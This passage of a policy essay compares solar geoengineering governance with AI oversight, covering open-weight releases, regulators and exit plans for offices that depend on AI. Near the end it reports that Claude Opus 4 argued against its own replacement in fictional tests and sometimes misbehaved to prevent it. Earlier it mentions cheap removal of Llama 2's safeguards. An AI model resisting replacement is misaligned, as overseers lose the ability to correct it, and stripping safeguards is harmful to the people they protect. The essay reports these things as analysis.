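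Mexico's government learned of the company's launches from press reports. In January 2023 it announced that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments, complaining that the company had acted without notice or consent and citing the 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity. The 2010 decision therefore had some effect, but the company moved its launches to the United States, where the Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about its activities in April 2025.

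At ten grams per balloon, it would take a million launches a year to reach even the 10 tonnes below which Parson and Keith would let research proceed. The balloons mattered politically because the company, which had no scientific programme, provoked a national ban that would also apply to careful researchers, who had no say in its actions.

Reynolds and Wagner (2019), in *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, argue that many private actors making small releases could together carry out solar geoengineering, perhaps with a government's secret support, and that states might find it too costly to control them. This is hard to imagine at full scale, because releasing 10 million tonnes of material a year would take ten billion balloons if each carried a kilogram.

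Stardust, an American-Israeli start-up, is a more serious undertaking. In October 2025 it announced $60 million in funding to test reflective particles of its own design. Just Security's *As Solar Geoengineering Enters its Startup Phase* reports that Stardust's chief executive has pledged not to deploy them without governments' approval. Politico reported in October 2025 that the company planned to start outdoor experiments as early as April 2026, releasing particles inside a modified aircraft at high altitude.

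Stardust is far from being able to act alone. If a programme costs $3 billion a year, $60 million would pay for about a week. The company needs governments as customers, which makes it more like a defence contractor than like Greenfinger. The danger is that it could sell one government the means to go ahead without the others. Because the particles are proprietary, outsiders depend on the company for the information needed to assess them. The pledge binds only Stardust, and Just Security warns that competitors may feel less constrained and could operate from the high seas, outside any country's territory.

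Private money is becoming more important in the field. *Geoengineering the stratosphere* (Chalmin, 2026), written for a campaign against geoengineering, describes a massive increase in funding for stratospheric research. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) covers a private meeting of researchers, advocates and funders. Even without a conspiracy, a closed meeting does little to reassure people who already suspect that a small group will decide for them.

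### Counter-geoengineering and conflict

Weitzman assumes that nobody can undo a free driver's cooling. If others could, the free driver might lose its advantage. A country that found the planet too cold might warm it again by releasing strong greenhouse gases, such as fluorocarbons, which researchers call counter-geoengineering. No country can do this today, but the threat of it could still change what a free driver does.

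Daniel Heyen, Joshua Horton and Juan Moreno-Cruz tested counter-geoengineering in a two-player game, which Heyen and a colleague explain in an article for LSE. Each player is a country or bloc with its own preferred temperature. The players can first join a treaty, then choose how much to cool or warm the planet. Counter-geoengineering always prevented the free driver from simply imposing its preferred temperature. Sometimes the players agreed on a level of cooling or agreed to do nothing, but when their preferences were far apart, they could end up in a costly contest, with one cooling and the other warming.

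Such a contest would bring back termination shock in a worse form. Suppose that one country cools the planet by 1.5°C and another warms it by 1.3°C, for a net cooling of 0.2°C. If the cooling programme stopped for good, the other country's warming would remain, and the temperature would eventually rise by 1.5°C. Net cooling therefore understates the risk.

A free driver might also face older kinds of retaliation. According to Just Security, SAI would be a poor weapon because nobody could aim it precisely or make it work at once. Other states might still see it as a hostile act if bad weather followed. Detecting its regional effects with confidence could take decades, so if a country suffered a drought in the third year, neither that country nor the operator could prove whether SAI was responsible. A 1977 treaty, ENMOD, forbids hostile changes to the environment, but no state has ever lodged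 a complaint under it.

Researchers have recently begun to take these dangers more seriously. Möller and Young, in *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*, think the field needs new concepts for more aggressive international politics. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, collects articles on what particular states and industries want from the technology, and finds that they increasingly appear to be seeking a strategic advantage. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) gives policymakers four scenarios set in 2036 for testing their plans. WIRED's *They War-Gamed Dimming the Sun. It Went Even Worse Than You Think* reports on a simulation and raises the possibility of a new arms race. Scenarios and simulations can reveal unforeseen problems, but they can't show how likely a conflict is, because the people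 playing governments bear none of the consequences.

### Publishing weights as a unilateral act

Even a country determined to deploy stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) alone has to keep it going for decades, while other countries can see what it is doing and impose sanctions, offer bargains or threaten the airfields. An AI developer that publishes a model's weights needs to act only once. Nobody can recall the copies, so threats and bargains work only before the release.

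Several early cases fit the unilateralist's curse closely. In 2019, while OpenAI was withholding the full version of GPT-2, two young computer scientists from Brown University trained a copy with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They published it in August, three months before OpenAI released the original. They reasoned, correctly, that many other people could do the same. But when many people can each release a model, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone.

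In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a link to the files on a public message board. The probability of a leak rises quickly with the number of people who have access. If 1,000 people each have an independent 0.1% chance of leaking a file, then:

chance of a leak = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Most leading open-weight models in 2026 come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. These models trail the best hosted models by some months. American companies publish weights too. OpenAI did so in August 2025, for the first time since GPT-2, but like Anthropic it keeps its strongest models on its own servers. Governments have mostly encouraged publication, whereas no government encourages anyone to start SAI alone. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 and a plan that China issued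 the same month both supported open-weight models.

Developers have good reasons to publish a model. Customers with their own copy can't lose the service, outside researchers can study the model directly, and a hospital can run it without sending patients' records to another company. Publishing also wins users for a company that is behind its competitors. But the developer can no longer monitor use, correct faults or stop misuse. Safeguards don't last long either, and in 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of them from a large version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

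The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration weighed these arguments in 2024, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended monitoring them instead. That was reasonable for the models of the time, and for most models the benefits probably still outweigh the harm. But the usual test is whether a new release adds much danger beyond that of models people can already download. Each developer can truthfully say that its model is only slightly stronger than the last one, yet after ten such releases the public has a model that nobody would have agreed to release at the start.

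If a developer declines to publish a model, a rival may still publish something similar, because rivals can imitate a model without having a copy of it. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The imitation is usually weaker than the original, but its developer can publish it without the original's safeguards. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. Reuters reported in November that one American official considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it is only one of several factors.

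Restraint by one developer therefore only delays the danger. If open models trail by six months, withholding a model's weights keeps its abilities out of general circulation for about that long. The delay can still be valuable, because software companies could use it to find and repair the flaws that the model would help attackers exploit. This defence is roughly analogous to counter-geoengineering. It works less well against biological threats, because a vaccine takes longer to develop than a software patch. A developer that wanted a longer delay would have to make the model harder to imitate, for example by blocking suspicious bulk requests, or keep it from the public altogether.

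### Free drivers and ordinary competitors

An AI deployment fits the free-driver model if one actor can impose it on people who don't want it and nobody can undo it. Publishing the weights of a model that is good at breaking into computers meets both conditions. The model could enable an attack on a hospital that has never used AI. As with the five countries, the most permissive developer sets the level of access for the whole world, and the others' caution hardly matters. A small open model that translates menus doesn't meet the first condition, because people who dislike it can ignore it.

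Most hosted deployments are part of ordinary competition. When an insurer buys an AI system to process claims, it chooses only for itself and its customers. Its rivals can choose differently, and a regulator can order it to stop. The insurer may be making a serious mistake, but the remedy is ordinary regulation.

The race between AI developers works differently from a free-driver problem, though people often describe it as one. A free driver gets exactly what it wants, and a promise of restraint from the others would not change its mind. A developer that shortens its safety tests because a rival is about to release a model may dislike the result as much as anyone. Developers in a race would gain from an agreement they could all check, but a free driver has to be offered something in return for restraint, or stopped. Licensing and summit talks between governments could address either problem,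 but negotiators need to know which one they have.

Some hosted services start as competition and become more like free driving. Armstrong observed in 2016 that a large technology company can bring a product to a huge number of people at once, and that governments are unlikely to remove a popular product, even if it does a lot of harm to one group. A job applicant can't opt out of AI screening once every large employer uses it. The developer's original decision then binds people who never agreed to it, although a determined government could still switch the service off. If several developers offer the same service, switching off one would achieve little.

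A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights can learn something from rivals that held back a similar model, but it should ask why they did so. In their theoretical model, Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone cares only about the common good, so a refusal to publish is evidence of danger. A company, however, may withhold weights because it sells access to a hosted model, or publish them to win users. Testers with no stake in the outcome would provide better evidence, especially if they tried the model with its safeguards removed, as its first users may do. The developer could also host the model for some months before publishing the weights, to see how people misuse it while it can still cut off their access.

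## Who authorises deployment and who oversees it

No international body can authorise solar geoengineering or order a country to stop it. Some governments have twice tried and failed to get something much more modest, an agreed account of what the technology would do. AI already has more oversight, and a few of its regulators have real power. But nearly all AI regulators look for dangers other than dependence on AI.

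### Two failures in Nairobi

The UN Environment Assembly, which includes every UN member, sets the UN's environmental priorities. In 2019 Switzerland and nine other countries asked it to commission a report on carbon removal and solar geoengineering. The United States, Saudi Arabia and Brazil blocked the request, according to Scientific American, even after its sponsors had reduced the report to a compilation of existing information. The opponents wanted the UN's climate panel to do any assessment, and Switzerland withdrew the proposal.

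Switzerland tried again in 2024, this time with Monaco and only on solar geoengineering. It proposed an expert group under the UN Environment Programme. Many more countries joined the argument, and Biermann and Gupta, in *A paradigm shift?*, describe three main camps:

- African countries, led by Djibouti, wanted to look only at the risks, and wanted the text to mention their call for a global non-use mechanism
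- the United States, supported by Saudi Arabia, wanted natural scientists to assess benefits as well as risks, and to leave out ethics, human rights and regulation
- the European Union wanted a broad assessment and a reference to precaution

Biermann leads the campaign for non-use, but two researchers who watched the talks give a similar account in Legal Planet's *Countries failed to agree first steps on solar geoengineering at the UN* (2024). The last draft asked only for a paper on options for creating an information repository. African countries had supported a repository, but they could not accept a role for the World Meteorological Organization or wording that seemed to legitimise new "activities". The United States objected to collecting submissions from governments before neutral scientific information was available. Switzerland withdrew this draft too.

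The Assembly tries to decide by consensus, which is a very demanding rule for 193 countries. If each had an independent 1% chance of refusing a text, then:

chance that nobody refuses = 0.99¹⁹³ ≈ 14%

Real governments act in blocs, and a small one seldom holds out alone, so the true odds of agreement may be better. But sponsors still have to cut a text until nobody objects, and by 2024 they had already removed almost everything they could.

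The United States took much the same position under President Trump in 2019 and President Biden in 2024. Legal Planet's *The global conversation about solar geoengineering just changed* (2024) suggests that great powers want to keep their freedom of action. That explains the American position fairly well, but it doesn't fully explain the failure to reach an agreement, because African countries also rejected the final draft. Both sides could accept having no agreement, which left the research neither restricted nor endorsed.

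*UNEA-7 and the Quiet Conversation on SRM* (Hassan and Thompson, 2025) reports that no country proposed a text on solar geoengineering when the Assembly met again in December 2025. Governments also failed, for the first time, to adopt the summary of the UN Environment Programme's main report on the state of the environment. The next Assembly is in December 2027, according to Power Shift Africa's *UNEA7*. The start-up Stardust hopes to have a deployable system by 2030, according to *SRM Governance Horizons* (Peterson and Nicholson, 2025), so the Assembly will probably meet only twice before then.

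Biermann and Gupta suggest taking the question to the UN General Assembly, where countries of the Global South have a majority. AI provides a rough test of this idea. In 2025 the General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel on AI, and in February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. AI now has the kind of expert group that Switzerland couldn't get for solar geoengineering. But the panel can't authorise or forbid anything, and the vote doesn't bind the United States.

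### Assessments, registries and monitoring

Assessments have fared better than resolutions because an organisation can commission one without its opponents' consent. After the 2019 failure, the UN Environment Programme asked experts for a report anyway. In August 2023 the European Commission asked its scientific advisers for an opinion, and SAPEA, a network of European academies, reviewed the evidence for them. The advisers recommended an EU-wide moratorium on using the technology and reassessing the evidence every five to ten years, but no government has to follow such advice.

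A registry would let people see who is doing what. The US National Academies recommended a public one for solar geoengineering research in 2021, but there is still no compulsory international registry. The closest thing is a 1971 US law that requires anyone who tries to change the weather in the United States to report it to the government or face a fine of up to $10,000.

Without a registry, even the field's size is hard to establish. Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Who funds and who pays* (2026) counts more than $128 million of spending between 2020 and 2025, with the yearly total rising from under $6 million to over $60 million. Fewer than half of the payments it lists have a known amount, and the foundation thinks the real total is at least three or four times higher. The foundation opposes geoengineering, so it has some reason to present the field as large and secretive. Funders who think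 the estimate is too high could correct it by publishing their grants.

Monitoring is the most promising of these tools, because a country can watch the stratosphere without anyone's permission. Satellites already track volcanic particles there. In November 2024 *The New York Times* reported that American agencies were also building a network of balloon-borne sensors that could detect a secret release. But the network is vulnerable to domestic politics. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed closing the research office of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, whose scientists fly the balloons.

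In one of four scenarios by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, one country accuses another of preparing to alter the atmosphere and nobody can check whether this is true. Instruments that detect particles can't detect a plan to release them. The think tank considers independent monitoring useful whatever a country thinks of stratospheric aerosol injection. This seems right, because a government that wants a ban needs to know whether others are breaking it, and one that wants a programme needs to prove what it has and hasn't released.

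### Who gets a say

SAI would affect everyone, but most of the money and expertise are in a few rich countries. Critics say that researchers and donors from those countries are setting the terms before anyone else has a say. The UN Environment Programme said in a 2023 report, quoted by the Centre for Climate Repair (2025), that most people from the Global South "are not sufficiently engaged in current discussions".

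Critics have a good example in the Global Risk and Stabilization Summit, a closed-door meeting held in Reykjavik in October 2026. Heatmap counted more than 250 attendees from six continents. According to SRM360's *The Global Risk and Stabilization Summit 2026*, the organisers wanted to build networks that could "grow the field by orders of magnitude" in money and people by 2035. ARC, a climate programme of the American non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy, hosted the summit. ARC's *The Global Risk and Stabilization Summit* states that sponsors and partner organisations designed and led the sessions. Most of the sponsors were foundations or other donors.

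ARC published the names of sponsors, partners and speakers, and it offered travel money to Indigenous, youth and Global South leaders. This was more open than an earlier private meeting in San Francisco about geoengineering funding, whose organisers declined to give Scientific American a list of attendees. But DSG, which co-hosted a session at the Reykjavik event, reports in *Big ambitions, bigger questions* that people from the Global South and climate-vulnerable communities made up a small share of attendees, partly because the city is expensive and hard to reach.

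Nobody at the Reykjavik meeting had the power to authorise stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), and scientists and donors in every field meet privately. The complaint about such meetings is strongest when it concerns the research agenda. If donors pay for ten studies of how to deliver particles and one of how farmers in the Sahel would fare, governments will later know much more about delivery than about the effects on those farmers, and no UN vote can quickly close that gap.

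Two organisations are trying to spread the expertise more widely. The Degrees Initiative, a British charity, pays scientists in the Global South to model how solar geoengineering would affect their own regions. Its head, Andy Parker, co-wrote the 2018 paper on termination shock. In 2023 the charity announced just over $900,000 for researchers in 15 countries, about $60,000 per country. DSG works more with campaigners, officials and journalists. Both depend on donors, mostly in rich countries, and a sceptic could say the donors are buying goodwill. Thompson (2026), in *Engineering our Planet*, warns that a process that looks inclusive but isn't will provoke a backlash.

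People disagree about what the Global South wants. Biermann and Gupta think that, after the African countries' stand in 2024, researchers can no longer easily claim to work for the benefit of poorer countries. Hassan and Thompson, who work for DSG, heard a wider range of views from campaigners and young people at the 2025 Assembly. Some wanted a ban, and many wanted to learn more before deciding. One told them that not talking about solar geoengineering "doesn't stop it from being decided somewhere else."

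The two accounts are compatible, because diplomats can oppose using a technology and still want to understand it. The African group called for non-use and asked for better access to information in the same talks. It could influence the 2024 talks without its own climate models, as long as it had one agreed position and somebody to put it forward. But it would need its own scientists if the talks ever turned to how much cooling to allow, because it would otherwise have to trust the other side's figures.

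### Practising the decision

The Centre for Future Generations led two ARIA-funded exercises to find out how governments might decide about SAI. In the first, its staff and partners interviewed more than 100 people and held workshops with another 130. In the second, 22 experts assessed which influences matter most and how they affect one another. The exercises produced the four scenarios, all set in 2036. Besides the unverifiable accusation, they cover an agreement on restraint that comes under pressure, a company preparing a large outdoor test, and misinformation about an Arctic research programme.

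The second exercise was three crisis simulations, each lasting two days. Danielle Young of the University of Leeds led them, and 35 academics, campaigners, policy experts and practitioners played governments and other organisations. Each player had aims and limits on what they could accept. The players didn't agree on how to govern SAI in any of the three. ARIA reports that strategic competition and sovereignty drove the negotiations more than concern about the climate did. The players often overlooked the scientists, especially early on, and let misinformation spread. Countries that couldn't produce or check evidence for themselves negotiated at a disadvantage.

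The organisers built some of this rivalry into the design. BISA's *Exploring failure and frustration* (2026) describes the workshops as a way to study decisions in "non-ideal scenarios", and the setting copied today's international tensions. Without a friendlier version for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the failure came from SAI rather than the setting. ARIA also funds research, so it has an interest in concluding that governments need more independent research.

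Still, the result closely resembles what happened in Nairobi, where real diplomats argued over which experts counted and who should appoint them, and never got to discussing the climate effects. The finding about scientists is the most useful one for AI. A regulator who plans to rely on technical advice in a crisis should decide beforehand who gives it and when, because the people handling the crisis may not think to ask for it.

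### Four functions, compared

Overseeing either technology involves at least four jobs: giving permission before deployment, making the people responsible disclose what they are doing, independently checking those disclosures, and ordering a withdrawal if something goes wrong.

| Function | Solar geoengineering | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Permission before deployment | No international body; a few governments ban it at home | China for public chatbots; the United States informally; some sectors, such as medical devices |
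| Disclosure | Mostly voluntary | Compulsory for the largest developers in the EU and California, and soon in New York and Illinois |
| Independent checking | Anyone with the right instruments can detect a large release | Mostly by agreement with the developer; compulsory audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Power to order withdrawal | Only the state where the operator works | The EU, the United States and others, for hosted models |

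China has the most explicit permission system. Since 2023, developers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering them to the public. Hundreds of services have completed this process. The assessment largely checks whether the model produces content the government forbids, so it would reveal little about many other dangers.

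The American system is harder to describe. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would see the strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order says it doesn't require a licence. Within weeks, however, the government had used export controls against Anthropic's newest models and persuaded OpenAI to limit a release. An analysis in Lawfare in October concluded that this is a licensing system in practice. It lacks the usual protections for applicants, who can ordinarily read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. As of early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

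This secrecy draws the same complaint as the Reykjavik meeting, but the stakes are much higher because these officials can actually stop a deployment. When they acted in June, customers worldwide lost access to a model, and foreign governments had no say.

State laws concentrate on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks from January 2027, and incident reports within 72 hours. The version New York's legislature first passed also banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that clause. Illinois goes further than both states by requiring a yearly independent audit from 2028. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, its law is the first state law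 to do so.

The European Union has the strongest written powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which is nearly $2 billion for a company with $65 billion in revenue. In New York, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million.

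The Commission could stop the developer of an open-weight model from offering it in Europe, and stop companies from selling services built on it, but it couldn't withdraw copies that people had already downloaded.

AI has little more international oversight than geoengineering does. In September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents, Axios reported. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. The US treasury secretary said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no mention of that agreement in any written statement from the talks. The 2010 biodiversity decision on geoengineering is weak, but it is a written text that other governments can cite.

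AI governance is clearly ahead of geoengineering governance on disclosure and on the power to order a withdrawal. Geoengineering's one advantage is that outsiders can check for a large release of material without the operator's help. The UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers examine many AI models before release, but they usually depend on the developer for access. No international body can give or refuse permission to deploy either technology.

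### Who looks for dependence

Most of these laws have no test for how badly people would suffer if an AI system stopped. California's law, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a short list of causes, such as help with making weapons, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The list doesn't include the failure of a benefits system after its staff have left, however many people miss their payments.

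The American review also happens too early. Like a short pilot, it ends before anyone depends on the model, so it can't show what would happen if officials ordered the model's removal two years later. A review of dependence has to come after deployment and be repeated. Illinois's yearly audits will be frequent enough, but the auditors will check whether developers follow their own safety rules, not whether customers could cope without the models.

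A regulator with the power to withdraw a model needs, more than anyone, a list of which hospitals, power companies and payment systems rely on which models. In June 2026 American officials had to choose, during a crisis, which organisations would get Mythos 5 back first. With such a list, they could have made that choice beforehand and might have thought harder about the order.

Bank regulators have gone furthest in overseeing technology suppliers. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks and insurers must keep a register of their technology suppliers and identify which ones support critical work. Regulators use the registers to find suppliers that too many firms rely on. In November 2025 they named 19 as critical and brought them under direct supervision. The list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not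 OpenAI or Anthropic.

A bank that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud may list Amazon as its supplier in the register. The regulator may then miss the model unless the bank also lists the companies behind its suppliers, which the law requires only for critical services. The register also doesn't show how many people at the bank could still do the work without the model. But banks are already required to keep a register, and nothing comparable exists for most hospitals or benefits offices.

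## Planning how to stop before starting

A register like the ones European banks keep can show who relies on an AI system, but those people still need a way to manage without it. Preston (2016), in *Climate Engineering and the Cessation Requirement*, proposes judging any climate engineering strategy by whether people could later end it. He notes that leading advocates already describe their proposals as temporary. A promise to stop later is easy to make at the start, so a reviewer should ask for a plan for keeping it.

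The plan depends on why the programme stops. Parker and Irvine distinguish forced stops, which happen even though people want SAI to continue, from elective ones, which someone chooses.

### Forced stops

To stop the cooling, an attacker would have to disable most of a large fleet. Parker and Irvine estimate that more than 1 watt per square metre of cooling would take hundreds of aircraft, probably flying from many airfields, so a bomb or an earthquake at one base would disable only part of the fleet. Spare aircraft anywhere in the world could then replace the lost ones, since crews would have months to get them flying. A cyberattack is more worrying because it might ground every aircraft at once, and spares that ran the same software would presumably fail too.

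A war or an economic collapse could leave the operator unable to continue. Another country could take over if it had its own fleet, much as the European Union, China and Russia built satellite navigation systems although they could already use the American one. Parker and Irvine also work out how poor the world would have to become before nobody could pay. They assume a cost of $50 billion in the first year, which was above the highest estimate at the time, and ask when that would exceed 1% of the combined output of the 20 largest economies:

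$50 billion ÷ 0.01 = $5 trillion

They estimate output before the catastrophe at nearly $62 trillion, so it would have to fall by more than 90%. The United States or China could lose 70% of its output and still pay for SAI on its own with less than 1% of what remained. By comparison, the Second World War cut Europe's output by 21%.

Based on these figures, money would rarely be the obstacle. But a country that had lost 70% of its output might also lack fuel, engine parts and pilots, and it would have to feed its people first. If a catastrophe crippled every capable country, the only protection would be to have masked less warming beforehand.

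### Chosen stops

A government might end SAI because voters had turned against it, or because it blamed SAI for a drought. Parker and Irvine suggest several ways to keep such a decision from causing a shock. Fewer people would want an abrupt end if there were wide agreement before deployment and compensation for those who lose from SAI. If a side effect came from one kind of particle or one spraying site, operators could switch to another. Opponents might also accept a gradual phase-out.

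To guard against unforeseen harm, operators should ramp up slowly and monitor carefully, because they can still stop at once while SAI masks only a few tenths of a degree. If they added 0.2°C of cooling per decade, they would have about 20 years before passing Parker and Irvine's limit of 0.4°C. Parker and Irvine think that testing and ramp-up would probably reveal any side effect worse than termination shock. This is plausible for damage to the ozone layer, which instruments can measure directly, but less convincing for regional rainfall, where ordinary variation could hide a small change for longer than 20 years.

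### How long a phase-out takes, and who pays

Once SAI masks more than a few tenths of a degree, a safe exit has to be slow. The earlier figure of 50 years for each degree of cooling allows 0.2°C of warming per decade. At 0.5°C per decade the same exit would take 20 years, but most experts consider that rate dangerously fast. The 50 years also assume that greenhouse gases have stopped changing the temperature. If total warming must stay within 0.2°C per decade, the exit from 1°C of cooling depends on what those gases do in the meantime:

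| Effect of greenhouse gases during the phase-out | Time needed | Total warming by the end |
|---|---|---|
| They add 0.1°C per decade | 100 years | 2°C |
| None | 50 years | 1°C |
| They fall, which cools the planet by 0.1°C per decade | 33 years | 0.7°C |

Removing carbon dioxide from the air therefore shortens the phase-out and leaves the planet cooler afterwards. But removal at that scale would be slow. *Solar Radiation Modification: a multi-century commitment* (2021) considers a world that follows current climate policies until 2100 and then removes 5 to 11.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Holding warming to 1.5°C in that world would take about 245 to 315 years of uninterrupted solar geoengineering.

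In a 2015 paper that Parker and Irvine cite, Tim Kruger argued that nobody should deploy SAI without very large-scale carbon removal as an exit plan, and that the price of SAI should include the removal. The UN's climate panel estimates that each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C, so undoing 1°C would mean removing roughly 2.2 trillion tonnes. At an optimistic $100 a tonne, that would cost about $220 trillion, compared with $2 trillion for a century of SAI flights at $20 billion a year.

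Anyone who wants a cooler planet has to remove the carbon with or without SAI, as a supporter of SAI could fairly reply, but SAI can change how much removal takes place. In an economic model by Belaia, Moreno-Cruz and Keith (2021), the best policy starts SAI before carbon removal and relies on removal to phase SAI out in the far future, but having SAI available lowers the amount of removal. They distinguish this reduction from moral hazard because it is part of the best policy in their model. A government that followed that policy would still leave most of the cost of ending SAI to people not yet born.

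### Backups also protect a harmful programme

Spare aircraft and rival operators prevent accidental stops by making SAI hard to stop, but they would also hinder people with good reasons for stopping it. Parker and Irvine call this a "double-edged sword". If several countries can keep the flights going, no country can end them alone. A minority of the world's people, or conceivably a majority, could suffer serious harm and be unable to do anything about it, especially if they were poor. For example, if SAI weakened the rains in three poor countries, each operator could truthfully tell them that another would take over if it stopped.

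Parker, Horton and Keith (2018), in *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means*, examine whether counter-geoengineering could give objectors a veto. Besides releasing a warming gas, a country might neutralise the droplets by adding something that makes them clump together and fall sooner. Other countries would believe the threat only if:

- it cost little compared with the harm that the objector expected from SAI
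- its side effects were tolerable
- its effects lasted no longer than those of SAI, or not much longer

Sulphur hexafluoride, a very strong greenhouse gas, fails the last test because it stays in the air for more than 3,000 years. A country that believed the threat wouldn't start SAI, because it would gain nothing by doing so. But Parker and colleagues expect only fairly powerful states to have this ability, and they warn of dangerous brinkmanship between those states. The three poor countries would be no better off. The threat would also become less believable over time, because after decades of SAI a country that suddenly neutralised the droplets would inflict termination shock on itself.

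A voting rule would suit the poor countries better. Under Weitzman's rule, a quarter of the votes would be enough to reduce the cooling. This is compatible with keeping spare aircraft, which guard against a sudden stop, because the vote would start a gradual one. But the rule would work only if the operators obeyed the vote.

Lower greenhouse gas levels are a backup without this drawback. Unlike spare aircraft, which provide more of the same technology, they reduce the need for solar geoengineering, so an accidental or deliberate stop does less harm. In an office that uses AI, staff who can still do the work provide this kind of backup, while a second AI supplier is like the spare aircraft.

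### An exit plan for one office

In the earlier example of the benefits office, a 14-day outage does no harm if staff can handle 86 of the 100 daily claims without the AI, because the backlog stays within the safe limit of 200. Managers can set that capacity as a minimum before adopting AI, which limits how much the office relies on it. To withstand a stop as long as the 19-day one in June 2026, they would need to raise the minimum to about 90. This cap on reliance serves the same purpose as the 0.4°C limit for SAI, because an office that stays within it can switch the AI off at once.

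Managers can't tell fallback capacity from a staff list, so they need drills. Once a quarter, everyone could work without AI for a day while a supervisor counts the finished claims and checks them for mistakes. People can hurry for a day, so one drill a year should last a working week. With a capacity of 86, a five-day drill would leave only 70 extra claims waiting. With a capacity of 60, it would use up the entire safe backlog, which is a good reason to start the drills early.

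Suppose that the office ignored the cap, its capacity has fallen to 60, and its managers now want to stop using AI for claims altogether. They have to rebuild 40 points of capacity, where a point is one claim a day. If they can recruit and train enough people to add 5 points a quarter, it takes eight quarters:

| Quarters since the decision | Claims staff can handle per day | Claims that still need AI |
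|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 70 | 30 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 |
| 6 | 90 | 10 |
| 8 | 100 | 0 |

A safe phase-out can't take less than these two years, except that the office could save a few weeks by letting the backlog grow to its safe limit at the end. Starting from a capacity of 20, it would take four years at the same pace, and probably longer, because fewer experienced people would be left to train the recruits.

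Kruger's demand applies here too. If each point represents one employee who costs £20,000 to recruit and train, the exit costs £800,000. An office that saves £1.6 million a year in salaries could cover this by setting aside a tenth of the saving for five years. Many countries already require nuclear operators to set aside money for dismantling their plants.

### How much notice developers give

The developer may retire the model before the office is ready. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model is retired, and requests to the model fail after that. Customers of Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 had about six months' notice in 2025, but every retirement date Anthropic announced in 2026 gave customers 60 to 62 days. Anthropic also publishes the earliest possible retirement date for each current model, usually a year after release.

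OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialised variants, while preview models may get only two weeks. But in October 2026 it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on its developer platform. This fits the policy only if OpenAI counts them as specialised variants or had a safety or compliance reason, and it mentioned neither in its notice. Microsoft, which resells other companies' models, normally sets a model's retirement date at launch, 18 months ahead, and grants no extensions.

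| Company | Usual minimum warning | Capacity the office could rebuild in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days | about 3 points |
| OpenAI | 6 months | 10 points |
| Microsoft | 18 months, for customers who start at launch | 30 points |

None of these periods would be long enough to rebuild 40 points. Developers intend them for customers who are moving to a newer model, which is usually much quicker than rebuilding. But sometimes there is no newer model. OpenAI shut down developer access to its video model Sora 2 in September 2026, and its *Deprecations* page listed no replacement.

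Customers of the same model can also get very different amounts of warning. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, only 15 days after announcing the date (OpenAI, 2026). Business and education customers could keep using it in customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to an OpenAI help page, and developers have until January 2027. The people who had grown attached to the model were mostly ordinary subscribers, who got the least time, although they had some warning from the first attempt to remove it.

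Microsoft automatically moves many customers to a newer model when the old one retires. This avoids an outage, but a customer who hasn't tested the new model may not notice that it makes different mistakes. Both Microsoft and OpenAI also reserve the right to retire a model faster for safety or compliance reasons. They are right to, since nobody should have to run a dangerous model for another six months, but it means customers can't count on the notice period in an emergency.

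Anthropic has made retirement easier to reverse by promising, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic also plans to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences, partly in case models have interests that matter morally. Keeping every model in service would be too expensive, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026, remains available to paying subscribers and to developers who ask for it, but *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not promise the same for other models.

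Stored weights are a little like aircraft in a hangar, in that Anthropic could bring back an old model if the new one had a serious fault. But it hasn't said how quickly or in what circumstances it would do so. According to the 2025 commitments, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement in fictional tests, and sometimes misbehaved when it had no other way to prevent it, so customers would be wise not to put an AI system in charge of its own phase-out.

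### The exit rules for European banks

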